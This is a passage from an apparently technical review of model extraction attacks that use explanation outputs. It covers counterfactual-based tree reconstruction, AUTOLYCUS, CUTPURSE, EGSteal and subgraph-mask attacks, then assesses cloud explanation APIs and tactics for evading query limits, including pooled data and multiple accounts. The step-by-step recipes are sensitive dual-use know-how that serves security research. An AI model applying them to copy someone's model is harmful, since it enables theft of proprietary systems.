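An attacker cannot calculate the bound in advance, because $k$ and $v^*$ depend on the hidden model. The bound can also be too large to be useful. Each query leads to only one cell, so $v^*$ can't exceed $1/k$, and the guarantee always requires more than $k$ queries. Suppose the boundary has enough folds that the cells must be a tenth as wide as each feature's range. With 11 features, a single sheet running straight across the space would pass through ten billion cells, and a 95% guarantee would take at least 260 billion queries. An attacker could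 avoid most of these queries by extending each flat piece beyond the cell where it was found, but the theorem does not cover that strategy.

The copy is also inexact in cells where two flat pieces of the boundary meet. The boundary bends there, which breaks the assumption that it is flat within each cell. The proof treats these cells as few enough to ignore.

A related theorem settles for an approximate copy. If target and surrogate give the same score at every counterfactual, their scores elsewhere in the boundary cells differ by at most

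$$\sqrt{d}\,(\gamma_m + \gamma_{\hat{m}})\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the width of a cell, and $\gamma_m$ and $\gamma_{\hat{m}}$ measure how steeply the two models' scores can change. This result motivated the loss in Counterfactual Clamping. In the accompanying experiments, targets whose scores changed less steeply were indeed easier to copy.

The theorems about tangents and flat pieces require the exact closest point by straight-line distance, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six ways of generating counterfactuals. One, which minimises straight-line distance, usually produced counterfactuals close to the boundary. The other five, which included methods that change few features, return a real approved applicant or leave a safety margin, often produced counterfactuals well past it.

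Trained surrogates handled this much better than an exact calculation could. With 200 queries on the home-equity data, clamping reached a fidelity of 95% or 96% with five of the six generators and 82% with the sixth, C-CHVAE, which uses a second neural network to produce realistic-looking applicants.

### Copying a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests on single features, such as whether debt is above 0.4, with a label at the end of each path. The tests divide the input space into boxes, and all inputs in a box get the same label. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, but it still divides the space into boxes, so a single tree can reproduce it.

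Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this structure to copy trees and forests exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack needs an oracle with an unusual feature. The attacker chooses both an input and a box around it, and the service returns the closest counterfactual inside that box or reports that there is none. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with one box that contains every possible input.
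2. The attacker queries the centre of a box and asks for a counterfactual inside it.
3. If there is one, the attacker cuts the box at the new value of the feature that changed, and puts both parts on a list to examine later.
4. If there is none, everything in the box has the same label, and the attacker records it.
5. The attacker repeats the process until the list is empty.

Suppose income and debt both range from 0 to 1, and a lender approves anyone with debt of at most 0.4 and anyone with income of at least 0.7. The attacker needs five queries:

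| Box | Centre (income, debt) | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | (0.5, 0.5) | Refused; counterfactual (0.5, 0.4) | Cut at debt 0.4 |
| Debt up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2) | Approved; no counterfactual | Approve this box |
| Debt above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) | Refused; counterfactual (0.7, 0.7) | Cut at income 0.7 |
| Debt above 0.4, income below 0.7 | (0.35, 0.7) | Refused; no counterfactual | Refuse this box |
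| Debt above 0.4, income at least 0.7 | (0.85, 0.7) | Approved; no counterfactual | Approve this box |

Without the box, the service would answer the second query with an applicant whose debt is just above 0.4, and the attacker would learn only about a cut that the first query had already revealed. The answer "no counterfactual" is much more useful because it means that every applicant in the box has the same label as the one queried. An ordinary counterfactual also shows that no closer applicant has a different label, but with straight-line distance this region is a circle, and circles cannot fill a box exactly.

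### Comparison with an attacker who knows the tree

The order in which the attacker finds the cuts affects the number of queries. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with debt above 0.8, approves the others if their income is above 0.6, and refers the rest to staff. The income cut is closer to the centre of the square, so the attacker finds it first. The debt cut crosses both of the resulting halves, so the attacker has to find it twice, and the attack takes seven queries. Cutting at debt 0.8 first would have saved two of them, but the attacker had no way of knowing that.

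Khouna and colleagues measure this disadvantage with competitive analysis, which computer scientists also use for problems such as a robot mapping an unfamiliar building. They compare the number of queries an attacker needs with the fewest needed by someone who already knows the tree and only has to prove it correct. The competitive ratio is the largest value of the first number divided by the second, across all trees of a given kind.

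In the example, an attacker who knew the tree would need only three queries, one to confirm each of its boxes, so the comparison gives 7/3. For trees with $n$ different cuts, of which $s_i$ are on feature $i$, the competitive ratio in Khouna and colleagues' conference presentation is

$$\frac{2(s_1+1)(s_2+1)\cdots(s_m+1)-1}{n+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. (An earlier version of the paper divided by $2n+1$, because it also charged the informed attacker for finding each cut.)

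With 20 cuts divided equally between two features, the attack may need 241 queries, about 11 times as many as an informed attacker. With 20 cuts divided equally among ten features, it may need 118,097, more than 5,000 times as many as an informed attacker. Khouna and colleagues also prove that no method that only divides boxes and examines the parts separately can improve on this worst case, wherever in the box it places its queries. A different kind of method might do better, for example by using a cut found in one box to guess where to look in another.

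### Results on trees and forests

Trees trained on data were much easier to copy than the worst cases, which come from trees designed to be hard to copy. Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on decision trees of various depths, trained on five datasets that included Adult and COMPAS. They compared it with path-finding, an older method by Tramèr and colleagues that also recovers whole trees. The new attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries, although the difference was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

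The two attacks use different information. Path-finding needs no counterfactuals, but the service must reveal an identifier for the box each query falls in. The attacker then varies one feature at a time to find where the identifier changes. At the precision used in the experiments, one part in 100,000, locating a single cut by repeatedly halving an interval takes about 17 queries, whereas a counterfactual gives the exact position at once. The comparison is therefore between a service that returns ideal counterfactuals and one that reveals box identifiers, and few real services offer either.

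Path-finding does not work on random forests, because a forest has no single box to identify. The new attack does, and it copied every forest exactly in the tests on COMPAS, where the models used five features:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 130 |

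These are averages over five runs. A node is a question or a final label, so the largest forests contain thousands of questions, yet the attacker needs fewer than 150 queries. Many of the questions are repeats or have no effect on the vote. If each counterfactual changes one feature, 130 queries correspond to only about 65 boxes. An owner therefore can't rely on a forest's size for protection, at least when the forest uses few features. Forests on datasets with dozens of features might need many more queries, but Khouna and colleagues did not test those.

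They gave the older attacks, which train a surrogate on counterfactuals, 3,000 queries against the same forests. Those surrogates reached 98% to 100% fidelity on held-out records. The 3,000 queries were a fixed allowance, so dividing that number by 130 would exaggerate the saving. In the runs that tracked fidelity as queries accumulated, the new attack reached high fidelity with fewer queries. Unlike the older attacks, it also lets the attacker know when the copy is complete.

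### How close real software comes to the tree oracle

In the main experiments, Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, a program that finds the closest counterfactual for a tree or forest by solving an optimisation problem exactly. A lender could reasonably use such a program, since it spares applicants unnecessary effort. The attack works with any counterfactual on the boundary, even if it isn't the closest. An attacker who receives a point further inside can move it to the boundary by testing the labels of points between it and the original input, but this takes extra queries.

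The restriction to a box is harder to obtain. An applicant who receives a refusal letter cannot choose a box, although some explanation tools let users set limits on the features. DiCE, the tool behind the first counterfactual attack, often failed to return a valid counterfactual when Khouna and colleagues confined it to a box. They replaced it with a simple search that looks for suitable records in the training data and samples points at random. With this search, the attack performed about as well as it did with OCEAN, and sometimes better in its early stages.

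This kind of search weakens the guarantee of exact recovery, because the proof holds only if the service never misses a counterfactual that exists. If the search overlooks a small region with a different label, the service reports no counterfactual, and the attacker records the wrong label for that region and never returns to it. A real outside attacker would also normally lack the training data that the search used.

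When Khouna and colleagues tested the older attacks, the surrogates usually reached higher fidelity with counterfactuals from DiCE than with the exact ones from OCEAN, probably because DiCE's were more varied and did not all lie beside a boundary. A surrogate trained on ordinary labels cannot use the fact that a counterfactual is the closest one, whereas the Tree Reconstruction Attack relies on the exact position of the boundary for every cut it makes.

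## Do feature rankings and importance masks help an attacker?

SHAP and LIME return feature attributions, which give a number for each feature, and LIME adds the range of values that the feature falls in. These don't directly give an attacker the slope of the model's output, as a gradient does, or a point at or near the decision boundary, as a counterfactual does. An attacker can use them to decide what to query next, but the first experiments never ran the same attack without the explanations, so they couldn't show how much the explanations helped.

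### What the numbers contain

For a linear model, the standard SHAP value of a feature is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $b_i$ is the baseline, usually the average. Suppose the average applicant to the small lender has income 2 and debt 1, and the lender explains $z$. The refused applicant, with income 1 and debt 2, gets −2 for income and −1 for debt. These add up to −3, the difference between this applicant's $z$ of −1 and the average applicant's $z$ of 2.

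The attacker can't read the weights from one such explanation. A SHAP value of −2 for income fits a weight of 2 and a baseline of 2, but also a weight of 1 and a baseline of 3. A gradient would give the weight directly. Unlike a counterfactual, the SHAP values also don't give an income at which the lender's decision would change.

A second explanation resolves the ambiguity if the model is linear. An applicant with income 3 and debt 0 gets SHAP values of 2 for income and 1 for debt. The income value rose by 4 when income rose by 2, so the weight is 2. The debt value rose by 2 when debt fell by 2, so the weight is −1. Two SHAP explanations and one score are therefore enough to copy the whole model, provided the values are exact and the baseline is fixed. The published attacks on tabular models use SHAP only to rank the features by importance.

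For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into four ranges at the quartiles of a set of background data. It then reports a weight for the range that the input falls in, along with the range's edges. These edges depend only on the background data, though they are easy to mistake for the model's decision boundary. If a lender replaced its model with one that approved everybody, the edges would not change.

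### AUTOLYCUS

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, designed the first extraction attack that uses LIME and SHAP on models of this kind. The attacker knows the type of model (a decision tree, say), the names of the classes and the permitted range of each feature, and starts with a few realistic records from each class. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker queries a record and receives its label and explanation.
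2. The attacker picks the features that the explanation ranks highest, usually the top three.
3. For each of these, the attacker makes new records that change only that feature. With LIME, the new value lies just beside an edge of the reported range. With SHAP, the attacker adds or subtracts a step chosen in advance.
4. The new records join the end of a queue, so the attack explores around every starting record before going deeper into any one of them.
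5. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the labelled records.

The attacker also stops collecting records from a class once it has enough of them, so that common classes don't crowd out rare ones.

Crop is a dataset for recommending crops from seven soil and weather measurements. In one example, a decision tree recommends oranges for a record with a humidity of 91.71 and a potassium level of 9. LIME ranks humidity first, and the attacker's next record has a humidity of 88.49, just beside the edge of the range LIME gives. SHAP ranks potassium and humidity highest but gives no new values to try. An attacker using a step of 10 tries a potassium level of 19, since −1 is impossible, but cannot know whether 10 is a sensible step.

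Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. The budget was 100 queries for the two smallest datasets and 1,000 for the others. They compared their best results with earlier attacks that recover a model exactly:

| Target | Queries for an exact copy | Queries for AUTOLYCUS | Fidelity of AUTOLYCUS |
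|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, logistic regression | 644 | 100 | 100% |
| Iris, decision tree | 246 | 10 | 100% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1,485 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Adult, decision tree | 18,323 | 1,000 | 93.7% |

On a breast cancer dataset, AUTOLYCUS reached 99.2% against logistic regression with 100 queries. The original paper says this is 6.4 times fewer than equation-solving would need, but nobody had published a query count for equation-solving on that dataset. Oksuz and colleagues accept in their later survey that the comparison does not give that ratio.

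The other ratios are also hard to interpret. The earlier attacks recover the entire model, whereas AUTOLYCUS only needs a surrogate that matches it on most test records. Iris contains 150 flowers of three species and is so simple that ten queries are enough for most types of model. On the breast cancer data, surrogates trained on five real records per class could be fairly accurate without any queries.

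Results varied more on harder datasets. On Nursery, whose features are all categorical, average fidelity was about 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP. On Mushroom, also categorical, LIME attacks copied decision trees and logistic regression almost perfectly, but SHAP attacks on most models did little better than training on the starting records. On Adult, an attacker who followed only the top-ranked feature never exceeded 77% fidelity against logistic regression, while one who followed the top five reached 95%.

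AUTOLYCUS fails on images explained pixel by pixel. Individual pixels all have about the same importance, so a ranking doesn't help the attacker choose which ones to change. An attacker would need explanations of whole regions and a different way of generating queries. The attack did work on some small neural networks for tabular data, and it produced a nearly perfect copy on the breast cancer data. On the Mushroom data, however, extra queries brought little improvement when the service used LIME.

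When Oksuz and colleagues added moderate random noise to LIME's edges, the copies unexpectedly got better, because the noise spread the queries over more varied records. This suggests that the exact edges contained little valuable information about the model, since noise should otherwise have made the copies worse.

### Testing one ingredient at a time

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the original experiments lacked. They kept AUTOLYCUS's method of generating queries and changed one component at a time. They used five of the original datasets and replaced Iris with Pendigits, which has 16 numerical features and ten classes of handwritten digit. Pairing these six datasets with the same five types of model gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they retrained the target model on ten different splits of the data and started both versions of the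 attack from the same records.

The first test replaced the explanation's ranking with a random choice of features, which should have made the copies worse if the ranking were useful. With SHAP, the ranked attack's fidelity averaged 0.16 percentage points lower than the random attack's (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). With LIME, it averaged 0.64 points lower (interval −2.53 to +1.18). A large average benefit from the ranking is therefore unlikely, although the effect in individual combinations ranged from a loss of 15.4 points to a gain of 9.8.

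The results don't follow a consistent pattern by type of model. SHAP rankings improved copies of decision trees by 2.6 points on average and made copies of logistic regression models 4.6 points worse, but LIME rankings made copies of decision trees 1.6 points worse. A ranking may hurt because the attacker keeps returning to the same few features, so the copy learns little about the others. The attacker who followed only one feature on Adult had the same problem.

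The second test compared two attackers. One stepped one unit beyond LIME's edges, and the other stepped one unit from the record's current value. Using the edges added 6.66 points on average (interval 2.70 to 11.14), and the largest gain was 41 points.

Most of this gain came from Crop, where the edges added 28 points on average, compared with about two on the other five datasets. The comparison attacker's step of one unit may explain part of this difference. Changing a rainfall of 101.14 by one hardly changes the record, while jumping to the edge of a range can change it a lot. AUTOLYCUS recommends steps scaled to each feature when the service uses SHAP. Testing a comparison attacker with scaled steps would show how much of the gain comes from the edges and how much from larger steps.

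### Making the edges at home

An attacker doesn't need the service to supply the edges, because they are only the quartiles of some background data. In the 12 combinations where the edges reliably helped, Magara and colleagues replaced the service's edges with quartiles calculated from the attacker's own records. The service's edges were no better than the attacker's, which came out 0.71 points ahead on average.

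The attacker needs very few records for this. Against logistic regression, edges produced from one record per class added 40.7 points on Crop, which has 17 classes, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. Pendigits needed more data. One record per class added 12.9 points there, compared with 18.6 for the service's edges.

The service's edges became valuable when the attacker's data left out most of the classes. With records from only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits, the service's edges beat the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. In this case the edges leak information about the background data, which happens to help the attacker choose queries. The missing starting records had a much larger effect, setting the attacker back about 20 points.

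LIME also has an option that places the edges where the predicted labels change most, so these edges depend on the model. Attackers could approximate them too, using the labels of two starting records per class. Results with the approximated edges ranged from 2.7 points better to 3.7 points worse than with the service's edges.

### An attack that ignores the explanations

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It first combines and alters the starting records to reach parts of the input space that they don't cover. Next it repeatedly halves the distance between pairs of records with different labels to get close to the decision boundary. It uses the rest of its budget as AUTOLYCUS does, except that it changes random features and calculates the edges from its own data.

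The table shows fidelity averaged over the five model types. The first attacker has neither explanations nor edges, and the third uses AUTOLYCUS's method with random features and edges it makes itself.

| Dataset | No explanations or edges | AUTOLYCUS with LIME | Home-made edges | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 50.9% | 77.5% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Pendigits | 52.9% | 59.5% | 62.4% | 72.4% |
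| Breast cancer | 72.3% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 79.3% |
| Adult | 79.5% | 80.4% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| Nursery | 84.9% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| Mushroom | 72.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 76.8% |

The two middle columns come closest to measuring marginal leakage, because the attacks differ only in whether they use the service's explanations. Over all 30 combinations, the attacker without explanations was 0.46 points ahead, with an interval from −1.25 to +2.19. LIME therefore gave this attacker almost nothing beyond what the attacker's own data could provide.

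CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points on the four datasets with continuous features and lost by 2.5 on the two with only categorical features. Neither figure measures how much explanations help an attacker. The win comes partly from better query planning and partly from scaling the steps to each feature, which AUTOLYCUS didn't do in this comparison. When both attacks used the same rule for steps, CUTPURSE's lead fell to between 4.0 and 5.5 points. About 1.7 points of the loss on categorical data came from CUTPURSE's extra phases, which waste queries there, and 0.8 came from not using explanations.

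AUTOLYCUS also does better in some cases when queries are limited. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE can use more than half on its first two phases and fall behind, although it had overtaken AUTOLYCUS by 250 queries in the examples Magara and colleagues describe.

The retest also produced much weaker copies than the original paper. AUTOLYCUS with LIME originally came close to 100% fidelity against logistic regression on Crop, but reached only 80.4% in the retest. Magara and colleagues point out that the original experiments trained several surrogates and reported the one that best matched the target on the test data, which a real attacker doesn't have, whereas they averaged over surrogates. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because retraining a logistic regression on the same data gives nearly the same model each time. Step size may also have contributed, since the original paper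 recommends steps of 0.01 or less beside LIME's edges for continuous features and the retest used steps of one unit.

### How far the negative result reaches

The attackers in these tests had advantages that a real attacker may lack. The service returned class probabilities, which CUTPURSE uses to discard uncertain records in its first phase. The surrogate always belonged to the same family as the target, and the starting records came from the same population as the training data. An attacker without suitable data can't calculate good edges, and so might benefit more from the service's explanations. The tests covered only default settings and simple models for tabular data, and no neural networks.

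Comparing CUTPURSE with AUTOLYCUS also can't show what the best attacker would gain from an explanation, because both are inefficient ways to attack a model such as the logistic regression on Crop. That model has seven features, so the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues could recover it from about eight queries with precise probabilities. CUTPURSE reached 91.6% after 1,000 queries.

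The tests also discard most of SHAP's output. They show that the order of the features doesn't help this kind of attack, but the SHAP values can reveal the weights of a linear model after two queries. Magara and colleagues limit their conclusion to using the ranking to choose features. A service relying on this conclusion would have to publish only the ranking, or at least check that an attacker couldn't use its SHAP values for the subtraction in the loan example.

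Quan and colleagues concluded, more worryingly, that explanations can act as a side channel, an output that reveals information its owner didn't intend to release, and so reduce the number of queries needed to extract a model. Their tests did compare attackers with and without explanations, but the explanations included raw gradients, which contain far more information than a ranking. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the results of Magara and colleagues.

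### Learning from the ranking of atoms

Attacks on graph networks use rankings differently. Ma and colleagues attacked models that classify molecules and give every atom an importance score. Their attack, EGSteal, trains the surrogate to rank the atoms in the same order as the target. For each pair in which the target ranks atom $i$ above atom $j$, it adds the loss

$$-\log \sigma(E'_i - E'_j)$$

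where $E'$ is the surrogate's own importance score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the surrogate scores the two atoms equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the right atom ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it puts the wrong one ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13. Using the order instead of the scores lets the attacker compare explanations on different scales.

EGSteal also creates extra training data without querying the target again. It removes or rewires the least important atoms and assumes the target would give the altered molecule the same label.

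On NCI109, a set of molecules, the attacker queried about 12% of the dataset. A surrogate trained only on predictions reached 74.4% fidelity, and the table gives the gain over that baseline.

| Explanation from the target | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 11.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.03 |
| Gradient | 4.10 |
| PGExplainer | 3.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 3.35 |

The surrogate computes importance scores with Graph-CAM, which helps explain why the attack did best against targets that used the same method or the closely related Grad-CAM. Graph-CAM multiplies each atom's features in the last layer by the weights for the predicted class. The average of these scores is the model's raw score for that class, apart from any constant term. A service that returns unprocessed Graph-CAM scores therefore reveals this raw score, broken down by atom.

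The last three gains are less certain. The fidelity of the prediction-only surrogate varied by five points between runs, and there were only five runs, so a gain of three or four points could be largely due to chance.

This experiment keeps most of the attack fixed, because EGSteal without its two additions is essentially the prediction-only attack. When Ma and colleagues removed the additions one at a time, performance fell most without the ranking term, which is good evidence that the explanations themselves helped. The effect of the extra training data is harder to judge, because an attacker could also make altered molecules by removing atoms at random, and they didn't run that version as part of EGSteal.

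The advantage over the best rival attack was smaller, at 9.3 points on NCI109 and 3.8 on Mutagenicity, another set of molecules. One rival matched the target's gradients, as Milli and colleagues did with images. On NCI109, that attack gained only 1.3 points over the prediction-only attack, so the hundredfold savings on small images don't necessarily carry over to molecules.

EGSteal did not improve on the best rival's fidelity on two harder datasets. On HIV, EGSteal reached 95.5% and the best rival 97.6%. Very few molecules in that dataset are positive, and the rival had the same fidelity in every run, so it had probably learned to give every molecule the same label. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model scores positive examples above negative ones, is less sensitive to this problem. EGSteal beat every rival on that measure by at least 3.3 points. On Tox21, which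 also has few positives, its lead on the same measure was 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs.

### Masks that narrow a search

A cautious service could return only a label and a mask, which marks each part of the input graph as important or not and gives no scores. Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?*, designed an attack for this case that searches for pairs of graphs that differ by only a few links but receive different labels. The two graphs in each pair lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, much like an input and its counterfactual.

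The attack first removes each link in turn and checks whether the label changes. This step needs no explanation output. If it yields too few pairs, the attacker estimates how much each possible link matters. For each link, the attacker makes several randomly altered versions of the graph, queries each version with and without the link, and records how often the label changes from the original. The attacker then flips the most influential links and repeats the process until the label changes.

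The mask reduces the number of links to test. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 possible links. If the mask marks five atoms as important, the attacker tests about 40 links, including those among the five atoms, those from them to their neighbours, and a few others. With five altered versions per link, one round takes about 400 queries instead of 1,530.

On all eight datasets in the main experiment, the attack had higher fidelity than a surrogate trained on randomly chosen graphs. The largest gain was on Tox21, where fidelity rose from 60.7% to 92.9%. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it rose from 94.3% to 96.0%.

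These figures don't show how much the masks contributed, because Nimase and colleagues gave each method the same number of training graphs, not the same number of queries. Labeling a random graph takes one query, while producing a pair in the second phase may take hundreds. An attacker with 400 queries could label 400 random graphs instead of completing one round of the search on a single molecule, and nobody has tested which would produce the better copy.

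The test sets also appear to be very small. The Tox21 percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 graphs, so the 32-point gain would be a difference of nine graphs.

Adding the second phase raised average fidelity from 85.2% to 92.7%, but that phase introduces the masks and the new search method together. Nimase and colleagues tried to separate their effects by running the search on randomly chosen parts of the graph, but stopped after a week without complete results. This suggests that masks make the search much faster, but it doesn't show that an attacker with masks gets a better copy for the same number of queries.

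Another version of EGSteal had only labels and masks, so it could make altered graphs but couldn't compare rankings. On five of the eight datasets in the main set of tests, it did worse than training on random graphs. Changing the parts outside the mask sometimes changes the true label, so the attacker trains the surrogate on a wrong label.

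## Could the attacks be carried out on services in use?

In most of the experiments, the attacker can send any input and get a complete explanation back. A company that hosts its model on a large cloud platform can offer this kind of access, but it can also restrict who sends inputs and show the explanations only to its own staff.

### Explanations on Google's platforms

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and hosting models. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists three feature attribution methods: Shapley values estimated by sampling, Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients scores over regions of an image to make a saliency map. The platform can also return the examples, usually from the training data, that most resemble the input. The list does not include raw gradients or counterfactuals, which the strongest attacks use.

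A caller may still be able to work out a raw gradient. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for explanation requests, callers can't change the attribution method but can choose their own baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is very close to the input, dividing the attribution by that difference gives almost exactly the gradient at the input.

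The refused loan applicant has income 1 and debt 2. With a baseline of income 0.99 and debt 1.99, the attributions for the approval score would be about 0.0039 and −0.0020. Dividing both by 0.01 gives 0.39 and −0.20, the gradient that was enough to copy the loan model. Miura and colleagues used a fixed blank baseline and needed two explanations for each gradient. The calculation follows from Google's documented interface, but it has not been tested as an attack, and rounding could make it fail on a large network.

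A caller can use the same request to ask for embeddings instead of similar examples. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its inner layers, and owners often choose the layer just before the output. Outsiders normally never see these numbers, but if the response contains the embedding of the caller's own input, as the documentation suggests, an attacker could train a surrogate to reproduce them as well as the predictions.

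An attacker can use these options only if the model's owner has configured explanations and given the attacker access to the model's endpoint, the address at which the hosted model answers requests. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* gives the example of a role that lets an account request predictions without controlling the endpoint. Google Cloud lists a separate permission for requesting explanations, so a company can sell predictions to customers and reserve explanations for its staff.

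BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, also trains models and explains them. For linear and logistic models, Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* gives the attribution as the model's weight times the standardised feature value. Standardising a feature means subtracting its mean $m_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_i$. If $w_i$ is the weight on the original scale, the weight on the standardised scale is $w_i s_i$, and the attribution is

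$$w_i s_i \times \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i} = w_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

This is the SHAP formula from the loan example, where two explanations and one score were enough to copy the whole model. BigQuery also returns the score. Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* lists the predicted label, its probability and the top feature attributions among the outputs. If the top attributions leave out some features, the attacker needs more queries to cover them all.

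The company's own analysts don't need this attack, since BigQuery has other functions that report a linear model's weights. The risk comes when the company copies the attributions into a report or an app for its customers. A developer can remove much of the information an attacker needs by rounding the attributions to whole percentages or showing only their order.

### Explanations on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms

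Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers an equivalent tool called SageMaker Clarify. *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes an endpoint that returns SHAP attributions with each prediction. The endpoint sends its response to the application that made the request, which may belong to the model's owner or to a customer.

A sample response from AWS contains precise numbers, including a score of 0.0006380207487381 and an attribution of −0.00433456 for the first feature. If an endpoint has an explainer attached, turning explanations off only sets the default. A caller can still turn them on for a single request, which AWS notes overrides the endpoint's own setting.

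AWS's *Model Explainability* names modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders" as the intended users, but adds that consumers and regulators also need to know how models reach their predictions. One of its sample questions is why a model rejected a particular loan applicant.

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard comes closest to what the counterfactual attacks require. It shows feature importance and counterfactuals for models trained on tabular data. In Microsoft's example, an applicant named Taylor would have got a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The counterfactuals come from DiCE, the program that Aïvodji and colleagues used in the first attack of this kind.

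Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* describes three ways of finding counterfactuals: sampling random points near the input, running a genetic algorithm, and looking up the closest suitable record in the training data. None guarantees the closest possible counterfactual, which is needed to copy a linear model with one query but not to train a surrogate. The lookup method also exposes a real person's record in each explanation it returns.

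Users of the dashboard can also choose which features may vary and within what range, which the Tree Reconstruction Attack needs in order to confine each counterfactual to a box. But most of these users are data scientists, product managers and risk officers at the company that owns the model, so they have little reason to steal it. Outsiders would see the counterfactuals only if the company passed them on. Microsoft expects some companies to do so, since its list of intended users includes providers who want to explain decisions to their own users.

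Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, though existing customers can keep using it. Both companies direct users to the open-source SHAP library, and Google also suggests LIME. Companies that switch to these libraries will still produce the same kinds of explanation, but each will write its own code to deliver them, so outsiders will find it harder to know what a typical service returns.

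### How large the query budgets are in practice

The table compares an attacker who has access to an endpoint that answers once a second with one person who applies for a loan every month.

| Queries | Result in the experiments | Time at an endpoint | Time with loan applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact copy of a linear model, from an ideal counterfactual | 1 second | One application |
| 250 | 90–98% fidelity to small networks, from counterfactuals | 4 minutes | 21 years |
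| 1,000 | 92–99% fidelity to the same networks | 17 minutes | 83 years |
| 2.5 million | Copy of a small-image classifier, without any real images | 29 days | Over 200,000 years |

At an endpoint, the first three budgets are too small to deter anyone. Even if each explanation took ten seconds to compute, a thousand would take less than three hours. At 25 cents per query, the price Quan and colleagues assume, they would cost $250. Many ordinary customers make more than a thousand requests, so a query limit low enough to stop the attack would also block those customers. Most cloud models are protected from these attacks because outsiders can't get the right kind of explanation.

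### A lender's refusals

A loan applicant can't choose inputs as freely as someone querying an API endpoint. Each application carries a name, and inventing an applicant is fraud. The lender also checks at least some of the figures, and some of the inputs may come from a credit file the applicant has never seen.

This rules out the attacks that depend on carefully chosen queries. To use DualCF, for instance, the attacker would have to apply again with exactly the income and debt that the lender just suggested.

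A genuine applicant could, in principle, carry out the single-query attack on a linear model with one honest application. The attack requires the lender to return the closest counterfactual in full, but a lender may instead give a short list of reasons, such as "income too low" or "too much existing debt".

Such a list contains little information. Suppose a lender gives four reasons, in order of importance, from a standard set of 20. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 = 116{,}280$ possible lists, so each refusal contains at most 17 bits. By comparison, the 13 significant digits of the score in Amazon's sample response could hold about 43 bits. A linear model with 20 features has 20 unknowns, which take about 200 bits to record to three significant digits each. An attacker would therefore need at least 12 refusals, even if every list were as informative as possible, and in practice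 far more, because many refused applicants would get the same few reasons.

### Pooled explanations and multiple accounts

An attacker can get round the limit of one per person by collecting explanations from other people. A comparison website could ask its users to upload their refusal letters and the details they gave the lender. Every application would be genuine, so the lender would see nothing unusual.

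Oksuz and colleagues recommend distinguishing between the person who sends a query, the person whose data it contains and the attacker. In a pooled attack, the applicant sends the query, which contains their own data, and the website is the attacker. Limiting applications per customer does not prevent this attack, because no customer exceeds the limit.

Pooling suits attacks in which no query depends on an earlier answer. One is the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, for which 250 applicants would supply as many explanations as the smaller budget in the table allows. Another is *RECAST*, which Zhao and colleagues designed for a fixed set of decisions. Both experiments used complete records and answers from a single unchanging model. Real applicants might misremember their figures, and if a lender retrained its model during the collection, the attacker would have answers from two different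 models.

The other way to get around a query limit is to open many accounts. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an extraction attack with few queries can look like ordinary use, especially if the attacker divides the queries among several identities. A lender checks each identity, but an online service may require little more than an email address and a means of payment.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

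A network of that size could send 2.5 million queries with only 125 per account. A determined and well-funded attacker could therefore make the large number of queries that data-free image attacks need, though copying most image classifiers this way would hardly be worth the expense.

### Attacks on commercial services

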